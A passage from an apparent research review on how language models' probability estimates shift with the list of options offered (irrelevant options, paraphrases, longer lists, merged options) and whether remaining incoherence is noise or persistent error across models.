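| Add a paraphrase of B | B and its paraphrase share the 60% | Together they can get more than 60% |
| Split B into real parts | The total rises only if the model had overlooked a part | The total can change even if every part is obvious |

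An irrelevant option is one that clearly does not apply, such as a sports topic for a message about a bank card. Adding one gives no reason to revise the odds between A and B, and under both the power rule and the ignorance prior those odds stay the same. If they change, the list must be affecting the answer in a way that neither of them accounts for.

Listing a paraphrase of option B adds a label but no new possibility. If a readout scored both wordings the same, the odds of B would still double, raising its total from 60% to 75%.

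The usual unpacking experiment splits B into real parts. If the shift comes from the model's estimate, obscure parts should raise the total more than obvious ones, because the model is more likely to have overlooked them. A list effect does not depend on whether the model overlooked anything, and it can lower the total as well as raise it. Both effects can occur at once, so finding a list effect does not prove that the estimate stayed the same.

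### Adding an irrelevant option

Rajput and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis before sending the 299,463 requests of their main test to Jev. The table shows how far each of the five kinds of added option they used typically moved the log-odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one on the two main sets of texts, after allowing for random variation.

| Added option | Shift in log-odds |
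|---|---|
| A topic from another domain | 0.20–0.23 |
| A random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 |
| A label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 |
| A label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 |
| A paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 |

The topic from another domain received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet it moved the odds about as much as a random label did. An overlooked possibility cannot explain this shift, because the new option was not a serious possibility. Rescaling cannot explain it either, because it leaves the ratio of two probabilities unchanged. The shifts in the Qwen token-probability readout were even larger, at 0.70 to 1.10.

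Rajput and colleagues ran two further checks on Jev that narrow down the cause. First, they replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the original text into a description, but the shifts were as large as before or larger. Second, they added as many as 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same request. This changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006, so the shift depends on the options within a question, not on how much else the request contains.

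All three authors work at a company, AltSlate Labs. They relied on an AI model, Claude, to check whether the similar labels could also have been correct. They measured the shifts only on texts where both original labels got at least 5%, about a quarter of the total, so the effect on easier texts is unknown.

*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang et al., 2026) uses a theorem by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce to explain why such shifts are hard to avoid. The odds between two options are independent of the rest of the list only if the readout scores each option alone and then divides each score by the total. This isn't guaranteed when a model answers with a letter, because the model computes each letter's probability from the whole prompt. An extra option also changes the letters and positions of the options that follow it.

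Teng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, to answer with letters, shuffling the options during training. Adding an irrelevant option still moved about four percentage points of probability among the original options, and about 3% of answers changed from one original option to another. They also tested Jev with ten irrelevant options per question. At least one of the ten changed which original option Jev chose on 10.9% of questions, compared with 5.1% when they sent identical copies of the question instead.

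Even an option that seems irrelevant can carry information about the question, so a change in the odds could sometimes reflect a new estimate. A list of diagnoses that includes sepsis, for example, suggests a seriously ill patient. Teng and colleagues show that models respond to what an option states about the others. When they added an option stating that a particular wrong answer was correct, between 3% and 55% of decisions moved to that answer, depending on the readout. But it is hard to believe that a new estimate explains the shifts of 0.20 or more that Rajput and colleagues found when they added a news topic to a choice between two kinds of bank enquiry.

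Opinion surveys are a less clear case. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, scored the possible answers to survey questions with PaLM, an older Google model. For the question "How important is family in your life?", the model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without the little-used answer "not at all important", the figures might be 75% and 15%, a log-odds shift of 0.88. Johnson uses these numbers to illustrate a pattern that recurred in the tests. But the missing answer was not strictly irrelevant. Without it, "not very important" is the lowest point on the scale and has to cover everyone below it, so its meaning changes.

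### Adding a paraphrase

Rajput and colleagues used the paraphrase to distinguish between two models of choice. In Luce's model, every option has a fixed strength, and its probability is its share of the total strength. In a well-known counterexample, a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus becomes available, Luce's model gives each vehicle a probability of one third, so the chance of going by car falls even though the traveller has no new kind of transport.

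Amos Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model avoids this. The chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. The two buses share every feature that matters, so they are kept or discarded together. The car's probability stays at one half, and each bus gets one quarter.

The same reasoning applies to a correct label, a wrong label and a paraphrase of the wrong one. The table compares the two predictions with the average probabilities from Jev.

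| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's model predicts | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev after the addition | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong label rose by 0.37, about halfway between the 0 predicted by Luce's model and the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects. The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the wrong label and its paraphrase did not split the rest equally.

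The combined probability of the wrong label and its paraphrase is more useful for comparing the two explanations of unpacking than how that probability is split between them. In Jev it rose from 0.344 to 0.360, so adding another name for the same thing had little effect on average. In the Qwen readout the combined log-odds rose by 0.43, a much larger change. A rise of that size in an unpacking experiment with token probabilities would be weak evidence that the model had considered anything new, since a paraphrase alone can produce one.

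However, subtracting 0.43 from an unpacking shift would overcorrect it, because a real part should score lower than a paraphrase of the whole. Competition among wordings also complicates the correction, since Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording for a quarter of the texts.

### Longer lists

Unpacking usually makes a list longer, so length alone could contribute to the shift. Rajput and colleagues kept the correct label and the wrong one in the first two positions and added as many as 253 other labels.

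| Number of options | Shift with unrelated labels added | Shift with labels from the same subject added first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

With 255 options, the unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability. They also moved the odds against the correct label, by 0.31 on average, and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) repeated the test on Laya, an open model that also returns a probability for each option. They built their lists so that each longer one contained all the shorter ones, and measured the log-odds of the correct option against one fixed rival. Each doubling of the list raised these log-odds by 0.24 to 0.54 in the released version of Laya and by 0.80 to 2.07 in a version they had trained further.

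These figures describe the model's internal scores, before the program divides them by a temperature. The further-trained version uses a temperature of 5, so its reported log-odds moved by only 0.16 to 0.41 per doubling. In the released version, the temperature depends on the length of the list, and is 1.91 for two options and 1.00 for six to ten. On one set of questions, about requests to a personnel department, the average gap between the internal scores grew from 3.6 with two options to 4.3 with ten. After division by the two temperatures, the reported log-odds rose from 1.9 to 4.3. If the temperature had stayed at 1.91, they would have risen only to about 2.3. Most of this shift therefore came from the program's temperature setting rather than from the model's internal scores.

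Longer lists favoured the correct option in Laya but worked against it in Jev when the added labels were unrelated, so a single correction for list length would not work for both models. Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were to the rival, and a language model wrote their test messages. Their experiment confirms that the odds depend on the list but does not show why.

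They also asked about the correct option and each rival in separate two-option questions, and combined the results as Luce's model would. This predicted accuracy on the full list to within 4.7 percentage points, but the predicted probability of the correct option was off by 9 to 23 points on average. The list therefore affected the choice much less than it affected the probability, which is what a credence depends on.

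An option's position can add to the effect of list length. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that probability concentrates on the earliest options as a list grows, even when the option numbers run in reverse. Mondal and colleagues found a similar preference for the first letter. If a researcher unpacks only the last option on a list, the first option may gain probability just because the list is longer.

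### Splitting an option into real parts

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) come closest to an unpacking experiment in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*. They used the d3 models, which give a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions about images. They merged some options into one, such as "upper left or bottom right", and compared its probability with the sum of the separate options' probabilities. The comparison covered 3,427 merged options from 1,050 questions.

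In the smallest d3 model, a merged option got 11.5 percentage points less on average than its members got in total when listed separately. Splitting it would therefore raise the total, as unpacking does in people. But splitting adds no new possibilities, because the merged option already names every member. If overlooked possibilities caused the gap, it should also be smaller when the model answers the original question correctly, but it was nearly the same for correct answers (11.0 points) and wrong ones (12.2 points). Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in Jev's answers about text.

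The number of options does not fully explain the result either. When asked where a guitar is in relation to a dog, the model gives "upper left" 98%. When the only options are "upper left or bottom right" and "center", the merged option gets 31%. Even complete reliance on the ignorance prior would give it 50%. In 31% of cases, a merged option got at least five percentage points less than its most probable member did when listed separately.

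Noh and colleagues found that averaging the members' strengths predicts a merged option's strength better than adding them. In the smallest model, the best predictor was the geometric mean, which for two members is the square root of their product. Suppose three options have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the first two are merged. Relative to the third, their strengths are 1.25 and 0.25. The sum, 1.5, would give the merged option a probability of 60%, while the geometric mean, 0.56, would give it 36%. An unlikely member therefore lowers the merged option's probability, as if the model were scoring how well the whole phrase fits the image.

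This effect depends on how an option is described as well as on the list, so it could also appear when the model judges each option separately. Noh and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question per option, and the average discrepancy between the merged and the original answers fell only from 14.8 to 11.6 points. However, changing the order of the options or adding an unrelated one still affected the answers about as much as before. The separate questions evidently had not removed the influence of the list, so the phrase "A or B" cannot account for all of the remaining 11.6 points.

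Noh and colleagues also trained the same model to reproduce its own original probabilities, added together wherever they had merged options. The discrepancy fell to 5.5 points, even though this version of the training used no correct answers. The model did not need new facts about the images to become more consistent, which fits a fault in how it turns its estimate into probabilities. However, the training changed the model, so this result cannot show what caused the discrepancy in the original.

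In these experiments, every merged option listed its members. A category such as "left half", which covers two corners without naming them, would test the estimate explanation more directly. No experiment described here compares obvious parts with obscure ones, so overlooked possibilities could still have an effect in addition to the list effects.

### Scoring each option alone

Since the list can change the odds, one remedy is to ask about each option separately, as a yes-or-no question. In Jev, this nearly removed the dependence on other options but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, and the loss grew with the number of options. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% when the options were listed together.

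Teng and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy when they trained a model for this kind of scoring. Their method, Prism-1, also scores each option by the probability of "yes" against "no", without access to the other options. But training compares the scores, so the model learns to score the correct option highest. Accuracy was 79.5% in Gemma and 78.0% in Qwen, against 80.4% and 77.9% for answers by letter. On a set of questions unlike the training data, Prism-1 did about four points worse in both models. Much of the loss in Jev may therefore come from comparing yes-or-no answers without training the model for that comparison, although the two studies used different models and questions.

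Scoring each option independently of the others removes one source of partition dependence, but the way the options are described still has an effect. The two parts of B can together get more than B does as a whole, as in the earlier example of separate answers divided by their total. Teng and colleagues point out that a paraphrase has a similar effect, because it takes probability from every option in proportion.

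### What follows for stated numbers and sample frequencies

No published study appears to have tested stated numbers or sample frequencies with the same controls, so we have to infer their sensitivity to the list of options from how each readout works.

Stated probabilities have an advantage when the researcher asks about one event per prompt, because the prompt contains no list of options. If a model gives 50% for "an infection" and 65% for "pneumonia, sepsis or another infection", the number of labels cannot explain the rise. The first estimate may have left out some infections, but the longer description or the mention of specific infections could also have raised the number. A paraphrase is again a useful control. If "an infection or an infectious disease" also gets 65%, naming pneumonia and sepsis was probably not the cause.

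When the model states all the probabilities in one reply, the list can affect them in several ways. Suppose it writes 40% for A and 60% for B, and the researcher adds an absurd option. If the model gives that option 5% and takes all of it from B, the log-odds between A and B move by 0.09 even though the model has only made room for a round number. A longer list also makes the model write more figures, which can affect their accuracy. Jhang found that asking for a weight beside each of several estimates raised the average error on Bayes problems by 2.75 percentage points, whereas using those weights in the calculation changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

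Sample frequencies show the same list effects as token probabilities when the model answers immediately with a letter at temperature 1. In a comparison with one rival, a shift of 0.70 to 1.10, as in the Qwen readout, would raise an option's share of the samples from 50% to between 67% and 75%. The smaller shifts typical of Jev would be hard to detect by sampling. A shift of 0.25 would raise the share from 50% to 56%, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,000 replies for each version of a question.

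If the model almost always gives its most likely answer, its answer frequencies would stay the same for most questions and reverse completely for a few. Adding an option other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of the bank messages. A model with the same sensitivity that always gave its top choice would therefore have stable frequencies for about 95% of such messages, but its underlying probabilities could still depend on the list.

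The nearest evidence about choices concerns preferences rather than probabilities. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), a language model guided simulated travellers between routes. When an inferior route was added, few travellers took it, but a larger share took the route that was clearly better than it. People show the same decoy effect when they shop. A preference can reasonably depend on the other options, but the probability that a patient has pneumonia should not rise because the list includes a less plausible diagnosis.

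Researchers can avoid the printed list by sampling answers to an open question and grouping them afterwards, but they then can't test unpacking by changing the options. To test whether naming a possibility such as sepsis changes the answers, they would have to mention it elsewhere in the prompt and use an equally long mention of something irrelevant as a control.

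## Is the remaining inconsistency noise, and is it smaller in stronger models?

If a model gives an event 50% under one description and 65% under another, the difference may be noise. Asking the same question twice might produce a difference just as large. If so, the averages of many answers to each version would converge on one number, which could arguably be called the model's credence. If the averages stay apart, the model's answer depends on how the event is described.

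### Separating noise from persistent error

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates the two by asking some questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For each wording, Potash measures the gap in log-odds between two estimates that should be equal. The gap for question i in wording k has two parts:

gap(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

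Here μ(i) is the part that stays the same in every wording, and e(i, k) is random error with variance σ². The average variance of the three gaps within each question gives an estimate of σ². The persistent error is then

√(average of (mean gap for each question)² − σ²/3)

The formula subtracts σ²/3 because averaging three noisy gaps leaves a third of the noise variance. If the value under the root is negative, the persistent error counts as zero. The table shows the formula applied to two invented models with two questions each.

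| Model | Gaps for question 1 | Gaps for question 2 | Average size of gap | Noise (σ) | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.6, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.6, +0.3, +0.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Second | +0.5, +0.3, +0.4 | −0.3, −0.5, −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both models have gaps of the same average size, but averaging over wordings removes the first model's gaps and leaves the second's unchanged. The second model's gaps also point in opposite directions on the two questions, so subtracting a constant from all its answers would not help.

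Because Potash sent each wording only once, this noise includes the effect of the wording and the randomness of a single reply. For sampled answers such as "yes" and "no", *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates the two. It measures variation as 1 minus the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. Suppose half of the prompts get "yes" 90% of the time and the other half 50%. The overall frequency of "yes" is 70%, so the total variation is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09, or 0.42. The average variation within a prompt is 0.34, and the remaining 0.08 comes from differences between prompts. Collecting more replies to the same prompts does not reduce the 0.08. If the two halves are the packed and unpacked versions of a question, the 0.08 reflects the partition effect itself.

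### Judgments as small samples combined with a prior

Random errors can also shift an average. Suppose a person judges the chance of rain by recalling past days, and misremembers one day in ten, mistaking wet for dry or dry for wet. If it rains on 20% of days, the person will on average recall 26% of days as wet (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). Repeating the judgment does not bring the average back to 20%. Costello and Watts explained incoherent human judgments in this way, and in 2024 Zhu and Griffiths considered their theory and one other for language models.

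The other theory, the Bayesian sampler, is a predecessor of the theory of mental sampling described earlier. Here the prior adds β imaginary cases in favour of the event and β against it to a person's N samples. If the underlying estimate is θ, the average answer and its variance are

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

With ten samples and β = 1, the average answer lies one sixth of the way from the underlying estimate to 50%. This is the pull assumed in the earlier example about natural causes. For an underlying estimate of 20%, single answers average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Averaging 100 answers reduces the random error to about one point but leaves the average at 25%. In this theory, small samples cause both the noise and the persistent error, and larger samples would reduce both.

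The theory also predicts how far from zero the results of Zhu and Griffiths's coherence tests should be. One test, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), has as many positive terms as negative ones, so the pull toward 50% cancels out, and the total from people's answers is close to zero. In a test with one more positive term than negative, such as the one for subadditivity, the pull adds β/(N + 2β) to the total, and with two more it adds twice as much. People and the four models both showed this pattern. The models' repeated answers also varied most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%, as the variance formula predicts.

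In both the GPT and LLaMA series, the larger model was more coherent, and its answers varied less and were pulled less toward the middle. This was early evidence that stronger models do better, though it came from one pair of models in each series. The results did not distinguish between the two theories. Zhu and Griffiths preferred the Bayesian sampler because of a mathematical parallel between predicting text and Bayesian inference, but they acknowledged that its main assumption may not strictly hold for tokens.

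### Seven recent models

Potash's test compares a direct estimate with a sum over cases. In one problem, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. Each answer came from a separate conversation, in which the model could reason before stating a number. The correct answers fit together as follows:

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes, if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes, if careless)

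0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374

This is the law of total probability. It divides the event "the plant closes" into two exclusive parts, but no prompt lists those parts, so the test is closer to comparing a whole with its parts than to an unpacking experiment. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each model's direct estimate was from the sum of its own answers. The mean gap covers 90 problems in their first wording. The last two columns come from 83 comparisons in three wordings, so they describe a somewhat different set.

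| Model | Mean gap | Noise | Persistent error, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

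On the probability scale, the mean gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Haiku. Noise was at least slightly larger than persistent error in every model, so averaging over wordings would make all of them more consistent. But the interval for the persistent error excludes zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap and nearly the same noise. Averaging ten wordings would reduce Gemini's noise from 0.50 to about 0.16, but its persistent error of 0.28 would remain. GLM's persistent error may be zero. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most questions and repeatedly wrong on a few. The persistent errors mostly differed from question to question, and the average tendencies were small and differed in direction. Haiku's direct estimates averaged 0.14 above its sums, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 below.

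The results are some evidence that stronger models are more coherent. Opus had a significantly smaller mean gap than Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer. Longer reasoning does not explain the differences. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. The gap also did not change systematically when different wordings of the same question led to more or less reasoning. However, the models ran at different effort settings, and seven models from six developers are too few to separate general ability from differences in training.

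### Where the gaps appear

Some problems gave every probability as a number, and others used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". The structure of the problem mattered too. Fault-diagnosis problems have one hidden cause. In the linked-claim problems, which Potash built from factual claims with invented names, the target is true only if several statements are all true. The table gives mean gaps in log-odds for three of the models.

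| Type of problem | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis, numbers given | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Fault diagnosis, verbal evidence | 0.044 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Linked claims, numbers given | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Linked claims, verbal evidence | 0.164 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

Giving a model every number in the prompt did not ensure coherent answers. With complete numbers, all seven models had gaps of at most 0.055 on the simpler problems, but Haiku still had a large gap on linked claims. The first row covers only five comparisons per model, but it is consistent with Jhang's finding that models can remove inconsistencies when a calculation determines the answer. Forecasts of real events usually involve verbal evidence and several linked steps, like the problems in the last row.

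Potash's test is also insensitive to the pull toward 50% that Zhu and Griffiths found. Suppose a model's answers to the textile problem all lie one sixth of the way from the correct value to 50%. Its direct estimate is then 33.9% and its sum over cases is 33.0%, a gap of 0.9 points. The pull almost cancels because the probabilities of "careful" and "careless" still sum to one, so the sum over cases is a weighted average of two answers with the same pull.

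If a researcher asked the same model for the probabilities of "the plant closes and the Gazette is careful" and "the plant closes and the Gazette is careless", the two answers would total 42.2%, 8.3 points more than the model's probability for "the plant closes". A small gap in Potash's test therefore does not rule out subadditivity when a model judges an event's parts directly.

### GPT-5 compared with people

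*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) examined judgments about combined events. It repeated with GPT-5 a study that had asked Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time given the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants. Each answer was a whole number from 0 to 100.

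GPT-5 gave a conjunction, such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri", a higher probability than at least one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. It gave a disjunction ("A or B") a lower probability than at least one of its parts in 18.7% of cases, compared with 57.5% for people. In a smaller test about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, GPT-5's error rates were 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain why it made fewer of these errors than people.

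GPT-5's probabilities for Trump and Biden in the same state summed to almost exactly 100%, while people's sums were off by about 25 points on average. This comparison favours GPT-5, because the prompt included its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could see its answer about one candidate when it judged the other. It could therefore have found the second number by subtracting the first from 100%, just as a model asked for joint estimates could make them coherent by arithmetic.

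The study does not settle whether GPT-5's remaining violations are noise. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that they come from a stable process, partly because the sizes of conjunction and disjunction errors correlated at 0.97 across the model's runs, compared with 0.03 across people. But "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the opposite of "Biden wins both". If a model's answers to opposites sum to 100%, an error in one kind of statement also appears in the other, whatever caused it.

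Small random errors could also produce the pattern that Imannezhad and colleagues found. The differences they report between the candidates imply that GPT-5 gave Trump about 91% in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If winning Ohio made a win in Missouri nearly certain, a coherent probability for winning both would be close to 68%. An error of a point or two could then take the answer above Ohio's 68%, but it would take an error of more than 20 points to exceed Missouri's 91% as well. Only 0.5% of GPT-5's conjunction errors put the joint probability above both individual probabilities, compared with 37% of people's. Repeating the same questions in several wordings, as Potash did, would show whether the same violations recur.

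### Direct estimates and sums over subgroups

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) split a population of people in two and kept splitting each part until they had narrow subgroups. They asked models about each subgroup and weighted the answers by the subgroups' shares of the population. The combined estimates often differed from the models' direct estimates for the whole population. They were also often closer to human reference data, a pattern that Wolf and colleagues call the macro fallacy. They conclude that models have relevant knowledge about subgroups but do not reliably use it when they estimate the whole.

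This could make a finer partition seem like a better measure of a model's beliefs. The partition effect would then partly reflect added information, as when naming sepsis brings in a possibility the model had left out. But combining many answers also cancels some of their random errors, which could improve the result even if the subgroup answers contained no extra information. Asking the direct question the same number of times, in different wordings, and combining the answers would separate the two explanations.

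Accurate totals do not require accurate subgroup estimates, either. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. The invented example below shows how both findings can be true. Young people make up 30% of the population, and the model's direct estimate for everyone is 60%.

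| Group | True support for a policy | Model's estimate | Error of the model's estimate | Error if every group gets the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 10.5 points |
| Older people | 45% | 39% | 6 points | 4.5 points |
| Everyone, combined from the groups | 49.5% | 49.8% | 0.3 points | 0 |

The combined estimate is much more accurate than the direct one because the model exaggerates the difference between the groups, and its errors for the two groups cancel. The average would still be a better estimate of the probability for young people.

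The readout can change whether direct or combined estimates are more accurate. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o either state the distribution of answers to a survey question or answer it as 100 different people. To match the real survey, 22% of answers would have to change in the stated distribution, compared with 46% in the combined answers. The stated distribution was still more accurate when the simulated people matched actual respondents.

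A similar comparison in *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) suggests why. The most popular option got 36% on average when the model stated a distribution, but 69% when 40 simulated people each chose an option. The two studies changed both the readout and the level of detail, so they do not show that a stated estimate for the whole is better than stated estimates for its parts.

In Potash's problems, where the correct probabilities were known, dividing a question into finer cases did not generally make the estimate more accurate. The sum over cases was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the sum was closer in 64% of comparisons for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. The sum also requires the model to estimate how likely each case is, which adds another source of error.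 In DeepSeek's inconsistent answers, these estimates were less accurate than its estimates of the conditional probabilities.

Dividing a question more finely can improve the answer. In a problem about battery charging, DeepSeek had to estimate what share of batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. It answered 67.35%, which was the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, but most of those came from the production line with better results. Its separate answers about the two production lines implied the correct figure, 60.5%.

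A large gap is still a useful warning of error. For every model, the direct estimate's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap does not show which partition to prefer.

### Improvement in one readout

The evidence that stronger models are more coherent comes from stated numbers. Potash, Zhu and Griffiths, and Imannezhad and colleagues all recorded the number a model wrote, so their results do not show whether token probabilities or sample frequencies are also more coherent in stronger models. Coherence can differ between these measures within one model. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for statements and their negations were more than twice as far from coherence as its stated probabilities.

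Training may even make a model better at stating probabilities while making its sample frequencies worse. Jang and colleagues applied the changes that turn the base version of Qwen2.5 into a chat model at different strengths. The error of its samples against a target distribution was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. GPT-4o, also a chat model, had an average error of 0.03 when it described target distributions instead of sampling from them. No experiment has followed both readouts through the same training.

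Potash's method would also work for the other two readouts. But a sample frequency near 50% from 100 replies has a random error of about 0.20 in log-odds. This is more than twice GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent error of 0.08, so a comparable test would need many more replies or questions.
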